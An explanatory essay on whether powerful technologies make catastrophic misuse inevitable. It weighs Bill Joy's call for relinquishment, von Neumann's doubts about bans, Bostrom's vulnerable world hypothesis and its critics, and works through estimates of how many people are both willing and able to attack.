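# Whether powerful technologies make catastrophic misuse inevitable or preventable by restraint

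## The question, and where it comes from

Catastrophic misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to kill or destroy on a vast scale. Scientists, engineers and philosophers have argued since at least 1945 about whether technical progress makes it inevitable, or whether societies can prevent it by holding back some lines of work. Today the argument is mostly about engineered biology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its vocabulary comes from Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in 2000. People listened partly because Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had spent a career building software and microprocessors. *Wired* reported replies from members of Congress, President Clinton's inner circle, Nobel laureates, theologians and schoolchildren.

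### Joy's argument

Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries by what people need to make them. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that hardly anyone could get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programs tended to require large-scale work. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge alone would be enough, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Government laboratories had developed most of the older weapons for military ends, but companies were developing the new technologies to sell them, and military and commercial uses were no longer clearly separate. Technologies that people can use for both beneficial and harmful ends are usually called dual-use.

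Joy's explanation of how one person could do so much damage depends on self-replication as well as knowledge. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or a self-copying machine keeps multiplying after its release with no further work from whoever released it. The scale of the harm therefore doesn't depend on how much the attacker can manufacture. Joy knew about runaway copying from 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

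Replication also makes accidents worse, and Joy worried about those, as he did about robots that would displace human beings. His essay doesn't separate these two dangers from deliberate attack, but only deliberate attack is misuse, and evidence about one danger often has no bearing on the others. Of his three technologies, biology now fits his comparison best. Joy judged that the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that would build almost any product from atoms up, was quite likely within twenty years, but none had been built by 2020.

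Joy feared "extreme individuals", people acting alone or in very small groups who were willing to kill on a vast scale whatever the consequences for themselves. He gave the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and seriously injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. He also cited Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a new contagious disease. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist. Much of his argument depends on the assumption behind this remark, that Kaczynski killed only three people because he lacked the means to kill more, not because he didn't want to. Joy may have been right, but Kaczynski picked his victims, and someone who does that may have no use for a plague. Joy did not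 estimate how many people would want to use one.

Joy first considered two other solutions. Leaving Earth would abandon most of humanity and might carry the problem along. Shields, such as the "immune system" of tiny defensive machines that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed, seemed to him too slow to build and about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He settled on relinquishment, the strongest form of restraint, which gives up a line of research or development altogether. He wanted to limit the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he never listed. He cautiously approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, so he was not asking for an end to genetic engineering. His proposal is therefore both narrower and vaguer than the word "relinquishment" suggests.

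Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. As Joy told it, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. He proposed a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, reaching into companies and computer networks. Scientists would also need an ethical code and the courage to blow the whistle. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Biological weapons were an odd model for this regime, since Anders Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that they lack treaty enforcement, although a strong taboo appears to have held back their spread.

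### Von Neumann's earlier doubts about bans

The case against relinquishment is older than Joy's case for it. In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked public figures, among them Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, to imagine America in 1980, and as The Free Press recounts, they mostly foresaw a fabulous future. The exception was *Can we survive technology?* by John von Neumann (1955), a mathematician, a founder of game theory and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. One of his computers had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb. He thought the trouble was geographic. Faster machines and communications had let people operate over ever larger areas in the same amount of time, and until the early twentieth century industry had room to expand. By the 1950s its effects were nearly global, while political authority was still divided among nations.

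Von Neumann wrote that technology is neutral and indifferent to purpose. He nonetheless considered its danger "intrinsic", rather than the fault of any particular invention, because the techniques that create instability are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones. One of his examples was climate control, where the most constructive scheme would rely on knowledge that could also be used for climatic warfare.

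He then dismissed the suppression of especially obnoxious technologies as a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Military secrecy, the obvious way to try, works for perhaps five years. A ban would have to be lasting and worldwide, since the military value of a forbidden technique rewards whoever breaks the ban. But an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary. Most important, he thought, prohibiting invention runs against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and he could imagine people accepting it only after the disasters they feared had happened. He offered no cure, and proposed instead new political forms and a long series of small, correct decisions.

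Von Neumann was thinking of states at war. His essay does not discuss lone attackers like Joy's, and an argument about what rival governments will do with a technique does not automatically apply to private individuals. The half decade he concedes also matters, because a ban that eventually leaks may still be worth having. Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, an economic study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, reads von Neumann as skeptical of slowing either selected technologies or science as a whole. Clancy adds that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a delay of several years might be quite valuable, since AI might bring protection against engineered viruses. The same reasoning underlies differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection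 arrives first.

Von Neumann predicted seventy years ago that people would exploit global climate control once it became possible. In 1977 states agreed to a convention against hostile environmental modification, and Sandberg reports that militarily useful weather control still does not exist. It is hard to give the treaty much credit, though. The cloud seeding that the American military had tried during the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, so giving it up was a weak test of restraint.

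### Three answers, and how they combine

Joy and von Neumann disagreed far more about bans than about the source of the danger. Their essays suggest three answers to the question of whether catastrophic misuse is inevitable. The first is that misuse follows from the technology itself, because somebody will carry out mass destruction once the means are cheap and widely available. The second is that restraint can prevent it. The third is that the outcome depends on people and institutions, so the same technology may bring disaster in one society but not in another, depending on motives, skills, laws and organizations.

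The idea that misuse follows from the technology is related to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes its social effects. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* splits that view into two claims: technical development follows a path beyond cultural or political influence, and the technology then organizes society. Opponents, as EBSCO's *Technological determinism* summarizes them, reply that society's desires and demands drive the development. It is possible to hold one claim without the other. Kurzweil (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil's reply to Joy, held that the developments were inevitable but asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, which accepts the first claim without the second. Joy came close to the reverse position, since he treated development as a choice but thought open access would have terrible effects.

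Someone can believe both that misuse follows from the technology and that restraint can prevent it, because the first belief is that disaster follows *if* the means of mass destruction become available to anyone who can learn. Relinquishment is meant to keep that condition from being met. The more firmly a person believes that availability leads to disaster, the stronger their reason to prevent availability. Joy ended his essay by writing that success or failure "is not yet decided", which would make no sense if he were a thoroughgoing determinist.

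Other writers accept Joy's warning but reject his remedy. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, quotes Joy at length and applies the warning to AI. Amodei heads Anthropic, which builds AI models, so he has a stake in the answer. He fears that if large numbers of malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would do it "sooner or later". Yet he rejects the broad relinquishment of whole areas of technology. He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because competing companies and authoritarian states would carry on, which is the point von Neumann made about competition. Amodei puts his hopes in safeguards on AI models, legislation and biological defenses, though he allows that bioweapons may be one narrow area where global restraint has some chance.

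### How strong a claim, and restraint on what

"Inevitable" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a catastrophe is possible, meaning that somebody could bring it about, and most of Joy's essay supports no more than that. A claim that catastrophe is likely needs a probability and a period of time. Joy quoted two estimates, the philosopher John Leslie's of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction and Kurzweil's of a better than even chance of "making it through", but neither isolates deliberate misuse. The strongest claim is that catastrophe is certain, in the sense that its probability approaches one if people wait long enough. "Sooner or later" sounds like this last claim, and without a date it is compatible with centuries of safety. Amodei's considered position is milder than the phrase. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely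 possible, but he argues that the risk is serious across millions of people and a few years. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls devastation almost certain at some level of technology unless the world has greatly strengthened its policing or global governance.

Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo developing, publishing or releasing a technology. People can exercise it at different points, as Sandberg's examples show.

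- Research: in 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private money and some state governments kept the field going.
- Publication: a 1952 American law lets the government keep patents secret on grounds of national security. The secrecy orders appear to have reduced later invention in the affected fields, even after officials lifted them.
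- Access: general knowledge of nuclear weapons got out, but governments could still restrict the raw materials, processes and key components.
- Use: a 1995 protocol prohibits weapons designed to blind people, and states adopted it before anyone had used such a weapon on the battlefield.

A rule on use does little against a person who does not care about punishment. Controls on access depend on a choke point, a scarce material, machine or service that dangerous work requires, and Joy argued that the new technologies would not have one. He therefore wanted to limit research itself. Five years later, he sought limits on publication. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people, and the US health department had put its full genome in a public database. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected in *A recipe for destruction*, published in the *New York Times*. They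 wanted international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications. In a passage that the Foresight Institute excerpted in *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, they also called for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against viral threats, although in 2000 Joy had seen no hope of developing shields against genetic engineering in the time available.

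Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties share the decision. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective. By his criteria, the technologies Joy worried about are hard to ban. Sandberg accepts this and expects somebody to develop "lightweight" deadly technologies eventually, whatever the bans.

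### Five premises

The argument that catastrophic misuse is inevitable needs all of the following to be true.

1. The capability will exist. The general form of this premise is what Bostrom named the technology completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give. Sandberg, who discusses it at length, stresses that the order of arrival stays open even if the conjecture is right.

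2. The capability will spread. Ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining, and Joy pointed out that anyone can copy them. American export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s for much that reason. Whether biology behaves like software is less clear. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in which the main obstacle to biological weapons is the difficulty of the research rather than access to materials. Part of that difficulty is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. Clancy expects AI to lower the obstacle, without being sure how far.

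3. Someone willing will have it. Will and ability must meet in one person or small group. Amodei suspects that they usually repel each other, since a person who could make a plague probably has years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose. His worry is that AI could lend the skill to people who have only the wish.

4. Defenses will not stop the harm. A contagious agent spreads on its own, Amodei notes, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organize very quickly and in large numbers. Still, a defense does not have to be perfect to matter. One that turns millions of deaths into thousands has defeated this premise.

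5. Nobody will intercept the attempt. Joy hardly discusses police work, but his own example bears on it. Kaczynski went on bombing for 17 years, until newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognized the author. Against a self-replicating weapon, that recognition would have to come before the first attack.

If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. That is alarming but far from inevitable. However, the last three premises concern particular people and particular attempts, and there may be many of both. Each new attempt is another chance for a willing person to get past the defenses and avoid interception, so the overall probability rises with the number of attempts.

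## Theory: the argument from what technologies make possible

In a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, made the most developed case that misuse follows from the technology. While Joy feared three particular technologies, Bostrom asks what would happen if any invention, including one nobody has thought of yet, made mass destruction easy.

### The urn and "easy nukes"

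Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent anything.

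Bostrom's main example alters the history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This is physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance.

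In this imagined world, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but he can persuade them only by explaining the danger, which spreads the secret. If he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, universities have to close their physics departments without being told why. Some of the dismissed physicists work out the reason, and scientists abroad make the discovery on their own. Taking away the materials is no easier, since a government can ban the making of glass but cannot collect every piece that already exists. Eventually nihilists, extortionists and people who only want to see what happens destroy many cities, and governments respond with informers, house raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

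The story illustrates well that nuclear weapons were hard to make because of a fact of nature, not because of good policy. It gives no evidence that another technology would make destruction on that scale easy.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more exact version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features.

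- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

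Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths, a share that Bostrom calculates is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic political change, and people might accept extensive policing to avoid something much smaller than extinction. The threshold is still so high that someone could reject the hypothesis and yet expect attacks that kill millions.

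Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists. People could change either, so civilization is not necessarily doomed. A vulnerability can also end. In the easy-nukes story, it begins when somebody finds the shortcut and would end if protection against the explosions became affordable.

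### Type-1 vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to cause devastation in the semi-anarchic condition. Joy had this danger in mind. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating technology, for instance because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war would win. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the combined harm is devastating, as it might be if global warming were far worse than it is. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident.

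Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easily people can use it to cause harm and how much harm they can cause. Bostrom compares three imaginary cases. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would certainly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, it might not be, because most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, one success would be enough, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did seek nuclear and biological weapons. Biology is the most discussed case because a weapon that spreads by itself can cause a catastrophe even if very few people succeed in making one.

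Easy nukes would let one person destroy a city, but not civilization. Destroying civilization would take hundreds of people, though they would not have to cooperate or even know of each other. Bostrom thinks it plausible that that many would exist. He argues that any person picked at random has some small chance of wanting such destruction, out of hatred, nihilism, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population would include people who do. The first attack would also give others the idea.

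He considers it plausible that no punishment could deter some small share of people, and that this share is more than one in a million. He does not base this figure on a count. The closest his paper comes to evidence is a comparison with malicious hackers, some of whom damage cities' services for money, political reasons or curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons.

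### How many people are both willing and able?

One person in a million, among 8 billion, is 8,000 people. All of them are dangerous if the technology is easy enough for anyone to use, but otherwise most of them can do nothing with it.

Suppose that only one person in 100,000 has the ability, which makes 80,000 people worldwide. If ability is independent of motive, the expected number of people who have both is

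8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.08.

An expected number of 0.08 means a chance of about 8 percent that even one such person exists at a given time. The same guess about motives therefore gives 8,000 potential attackers if everyone has the ability, but probably none if few people do.

Assuming that willingness and ability are independent is convenient but may well be wrong. The share of *willing* people who are able is what matters, and it could be smaller or larger than the share in the whole population. The table gives the expected number of people who are both willing and able, with 8,000 willing people throughout.

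| Share of all people who are able | Willing people are a tenth as likely as others to be able | Equally likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 80 | 800 |

Amodei suspects that people who are willing to cause a catastrophe are less likely to be able to, which would put the world in the left-hand column. The right-hand column is also worth considering, because a determined person can spend years acquiring a skill, and a group can combine one member's intentions with another member's training. If one person in 100,000 has the ability, willing people would have to be 12.5 times as likely as others to have it before the expected number of people who are both willing and able reached one.

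Advanced AI could change both the row and the column. If it helped everyone equally, the world would move down the table. But Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), argues that disturbed and unskilled people might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. That would weaken the negative correlation, so the world would also move to the right. The number of willing people could grow too. Amodei fears that advances in biology may permit attacks on people of particular ancestries, which could attract attackers who have no wish to kill everyone. They would not belong to the apocalyptic residual in Bostrom's sense, but they could still kill on a vast scale.

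These numbers count the people who are both willing and able to attack at one moment. They are not forecasts, because such a person may never act, or may fail or be caught. But a small chance of an attack adds up if it lasts for decades. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that the share of people who are able matters most. Going from one able person in 100,000 to one in 1,000 multiplies the expected number of potential attackers by a hundred, and no plausible change in human nature would do that so quickly.

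### Restraint and differential development

Bostrom rejects Joy's remedy in its general form. He defines technology to include scientific ideas and ways of organizing people, so stopping it completely would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that the permanent stagnation it would cause would itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

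He is much more supportive of restraint in particular lines of work. He would discourage research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly make up for bombs that are easier to make. He also advises scientists not to work on biological weapons and to think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthesis as a service, so customers wouldn't need their own machines. Such controls require a step that only a few people or companies can carry out, and the easy-nukes scenario has no such step. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual.

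The more general policy is differential technological development, which Bostrom formulated in 2002. It is compatible with technological determinism because it is meant to change only the order of inventions. A vaccine developed before the weapon it protects against may prevent a catastrophe that the same vaccine could not prevent if it arrived five years later. If the protection cannot come first, shortening the gap leaves less time for a catastrophe to occur.

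Scientists often defend dangerous work by arguing that somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's work doesn't bring a discovery forward, it wastes time and money. If it does, holding back delays the discovery. Even a one-month delay can matter if the technology adds to the risk every month until a defense is ready. This is a good answer to the claim that individual restraint is pointless, although it doesn't establish how long restraint usually delays a discovery.

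Differential development requires people to recognize a dangerous technology before they have it. Bostrom therefore gives the balls in his metaphor textures that hint at their colors. The astronomer Ćirković wants to go much further. In his reply, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that the urn makes invention look random, when each technology grows out of others. He argues that researchers could therefore map possible technologies, identify the black balls, and avoid developing them. He admits that critics may think the task too complex, and answers that people have often been wrong to call technical feats impossible. That argument is weak, since people have also been right. A more serious problem is that malicious people could use a reliable map to find the black balls. Bostrom warns in a footnote that risk assessment can itself create danger in this way.

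Somebody also has to pay for protection. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that markets supply too little safety because much of it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. He suggests taxes on technologies that harm bystanders, perhaps including an "AI danger tax", but recognizes that it is harder to tax a company for a future catastrophe than for damage it has already done.

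Even perfect timing has a limit. If attackers keep their advantage over defenders however far technology advances, differential development only postpones the trouble.

### Why fewer willing people might not help much

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

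His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so it is unclear how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization. He proposes a log-uniform prior for that number, which treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely. The number is then about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the required number lies between the residual's old and new sizes. That gap is a factor of two, or about 0.301 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2). Suppose the required number could be as low as one person. A residual of 1,000 people is three orders of magnitude above that, so halving it removes 0.301/3, or about 10 percent, of the risk. The reduction is about 8 percent for a residual of 8,000 and 5 percent for a residual of a million.

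Bostrom imagines a technology with which an average person could kill at least a million people. He considers it roughly equally likely that the true figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Causing 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, but only one or two if each could kill a billion or more. A residual of 8,000 attackers would be more than enough in every case, and so would 4,000.

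All this assumes that everyone who is willing is also able. When ability is rare, the expected number of people who are both willing and able might be 0.08. Halving the number of willing people would then lower it to 0.04 and cut the chance that any attacker exists by nearly half. Bostrom accepts a version of this point. He thinks closer screening of job applicants could make a "meaningful dent" in the risk during the first years of a dangerous technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. His pessimism about motives therefore applies once the technology has become easy to use.

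### Policing and world governance

Bostrom thinks the other remedies are only partial, so he turns to the two gaps in the semi-anarchic condition that governments could close. To protect against a Type-1 vulnerability, a state would have to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP.

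He also considers locking up anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. That could mean imprisoning about a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. He expects that the public would strongly support this after a few cities had been destroyed.

Bostrom doubts that waiting for such a clear warning would work, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave governments only days or hours. He therefore discusses building the system early and keeping it mostly switched off, though he admits that this alone would make oppression more likely.

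Policing inside each country would not be enough either, because if a single release could kill billions, one country with lax controls would endanger all the others. Global governance would have to make that country tighten its controls, and it would also be the main remedy when the danger comes from states. Bostrom has in mind only the ability to settle the few disputes in which failure would mean devastation, not a world government that runs everything. He observes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide it.

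He concludes, more cautiously, that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He would begin with smaller measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, tracking of key equipment, and better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

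### Is there any reason to expect a black ball?

The past is the obvious place to look for evidence about that probability. When the economist Robin Hanson wrote his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), many people in the technology industry were warning that guns, germs, computers and other tools let small groups do more and more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person could 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Sandberg, who examined an index of how deadly weapons are. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors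 do.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. That is true, but it does little to support the claim of a trend. A stronger reply is that Bostrom's argument does not depend on a trend. He worries about a discovery that *suddenly* makes mass destruction easy, and the absence of a trend beforehand would not rule that out. The missing trend is good evidence against the claim that individuals have been growing steadily deadlier, but much weaker evidence against the possibility of a sudden jump.

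But if a flat trend does not count against the hypothesis, it is hard to say what would. Nielsen concedes that people cannot test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even a disaster would show only that one was possible, not that it had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also includes no date by which a disaster should happen.

Nielsen nonetheless takes it seriously. He calls the danger "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that would be almost impossible to govern. He thinks many arguments about catastrophic risk rest on a basic disagreement about whether such recipes can exist. People who doubt that they can tend to accept what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the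 semi-anarchic condition continues. He held this view implicitly for most of his life, and he suspects that many technology enthusiasts hold it without ever having argued for it. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

Much of Nielsen's case rests on how badly people judge what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet whose atmosphere smothers ordinary fires but whose sand, if anybody learned how to light it, would start a fire that spread across the surface. The inhabitants would consider the danger absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry. He made only rough checks of whether such a planet could exist.

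Nielsen disputes the common reassurance that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened naturally. He argues that natural processes are random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand what they are doing can search in a chosen direction. This seems right for things that occur rarely or never in nature, and it removes one reason for confidence that no easy catastrophe is possible.

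These examples support Bostrom's statement that nobody should be sure the hypothesis is false, but they do not make the hypothesis probable. The bomb that Leahy wrongly dismissed was a terrible surprise, but it cost the Manhattan Project more than $20 billion in today's money, and a recipe for ruin must also be easy to make. Nielsen adds that the harm from even a real recipe would depend on more than physics. How far a disease spreads depends on people's immunity, and a fire does less harm in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. The same discovery could therefore be a black ball in one society and a gray one in another.

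### Would faster progress be safer?

If protection changes the color of a ball, slowing research might be a mistake. Maxwell Tabarrok argued this in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), a defense of political liberty and rapid technological progress. He objects that the draws from the urn are not independent, because a dangerous technology may have an "antidote". For engineered disease, the antidote might be vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems. If every black ball has at least one antidote, drawing more balls at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives before the danger or with it. When the antidote comes later, faster progress shortens the wait.

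Tabarrok distrusts regulators' attempts to steer technological progress because regulators make mistakes, and a poorly designed ban may delay defenses as well as weapons. Bans also mainly restrain people who are unlikely to misuse the technology. If an international body prohibited a cheaper method of enriching uranium, nuclear power companies would probably obey, but North Korea might not.

A commenter discussing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the model overlooks the difference between discovering an antidote and having it in use. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. The commenter granted that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which favors the defenders. Tabarrok replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is powerful and cheap enough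 to counter the danger when both arrive together. With that definition the model is consistent, but it assumes that such an antidote exists for every danger, which is what the two sides disagree about. Faster research also does not speed up building factories or vaccinating people.

Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt the assumption for biology. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", the strategy of investing heavily in protective technology, because biological weapons appear to them much easier to make than to defend against. They present this as a judgment rather than a measurement, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development. If they are right, speeding up all development would bring the weapons into use before the defenses.

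Uncertainty about which technologies are dangerous also does not justify speeding up all of them. The same commenter pointed out that people who cannot yet tell can study the matter further and avoid accelerating the doubtful ones in the meantime. Tabarrok himself accepts that individual scientists should avoid work that seems obviously dangerous. He objects mainly to governments imposing such choices on everyone.

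### When the remedy is the catastrophe

His most serious objection, which is to surveillance, also stems from that distrust of governments. Tabarrok observes that states caused the man-made events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. No lone attacker has come close to killing on that scale. A world state that watched everyone would have more power over its subjects than any of these regimes had.

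A world government would also have bad incentives. Its rulers would have to stay in power to do their job, which would give them a reason to crush dissent and to block any invention, even a harmless one, that might strengthen a rival. They would want weapons that nobody else had, so they might search the urn for black balls on purpose. They might also stop caring about humanity's safety. Tabarrok notes that existing governments keep paying wasteful farm subsidies because a few people benefit from them, and he sees no reason to expect a world government to resist special interests better.

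Bostrom writes that he will say almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future should look for unfamiliar harms too. He also warns against designing institutions around extreme cases, since for every unlikely disaster that more governance would prevent, someone may be able to imagine one it would cause.

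Surveillance could produce the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed set, and that totalitarian rule drives people into it. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. More surveillance could therefore radicalize more people, which could lead to still more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. By Bostrom's own log-uniform reasoning, doubling the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes. The effect would matter most where few people have the ability, because each additional willing person adds more risk there.

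Defenders first reply that critics have misread the paper. Commenters in the forum discussion insisted that Bostrom analyzes mass surveillance without recommending it, and that he acknowledges the danger of tyranny. They are mostly right, but he does write that a general capacity to deal with black balls that empower individuals would require worldwide real-time surveillance. Tabarrok considers even this conditional claim false, because good vaccines might be enough. One commenter answered that if vaccines were enough, the technology would not create a Type-1 vulnerability.

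That answer is correct, but the need for surveillance then follows largely from the definition, because a Type-1 vulnerability is defined as one in which the ordinary defenses of a semi-anarchic world fail. Whether any real technology will ever fit that definition depends on biology, medicine and human behavior.

Bostrom also replies that a surveillance system that a government builds carefully in calm times might forestall a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis. He adds that engineers could design the system to operate only with the permission of several independent parties and to reveal only the information that a decision requires. A commenter added that unusually strong surveillance might be necessary only for a limited period. All of this is possible, but emergency powers often outlast the emergency, and nobody has yet shown that such a system would resist abuse by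 a determined government.

Nielsen finds Bostrom's proposal extreme and wants people to try to design something better. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free and private as they are now. He presents this as a research goal and does not offer a design. He is surprised that Apple, Google and the American National Security Agency seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals, even though they know more about people than the East German secret police did. He also finds it encouraging that existing surveillance systems have so little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious room for improvement.

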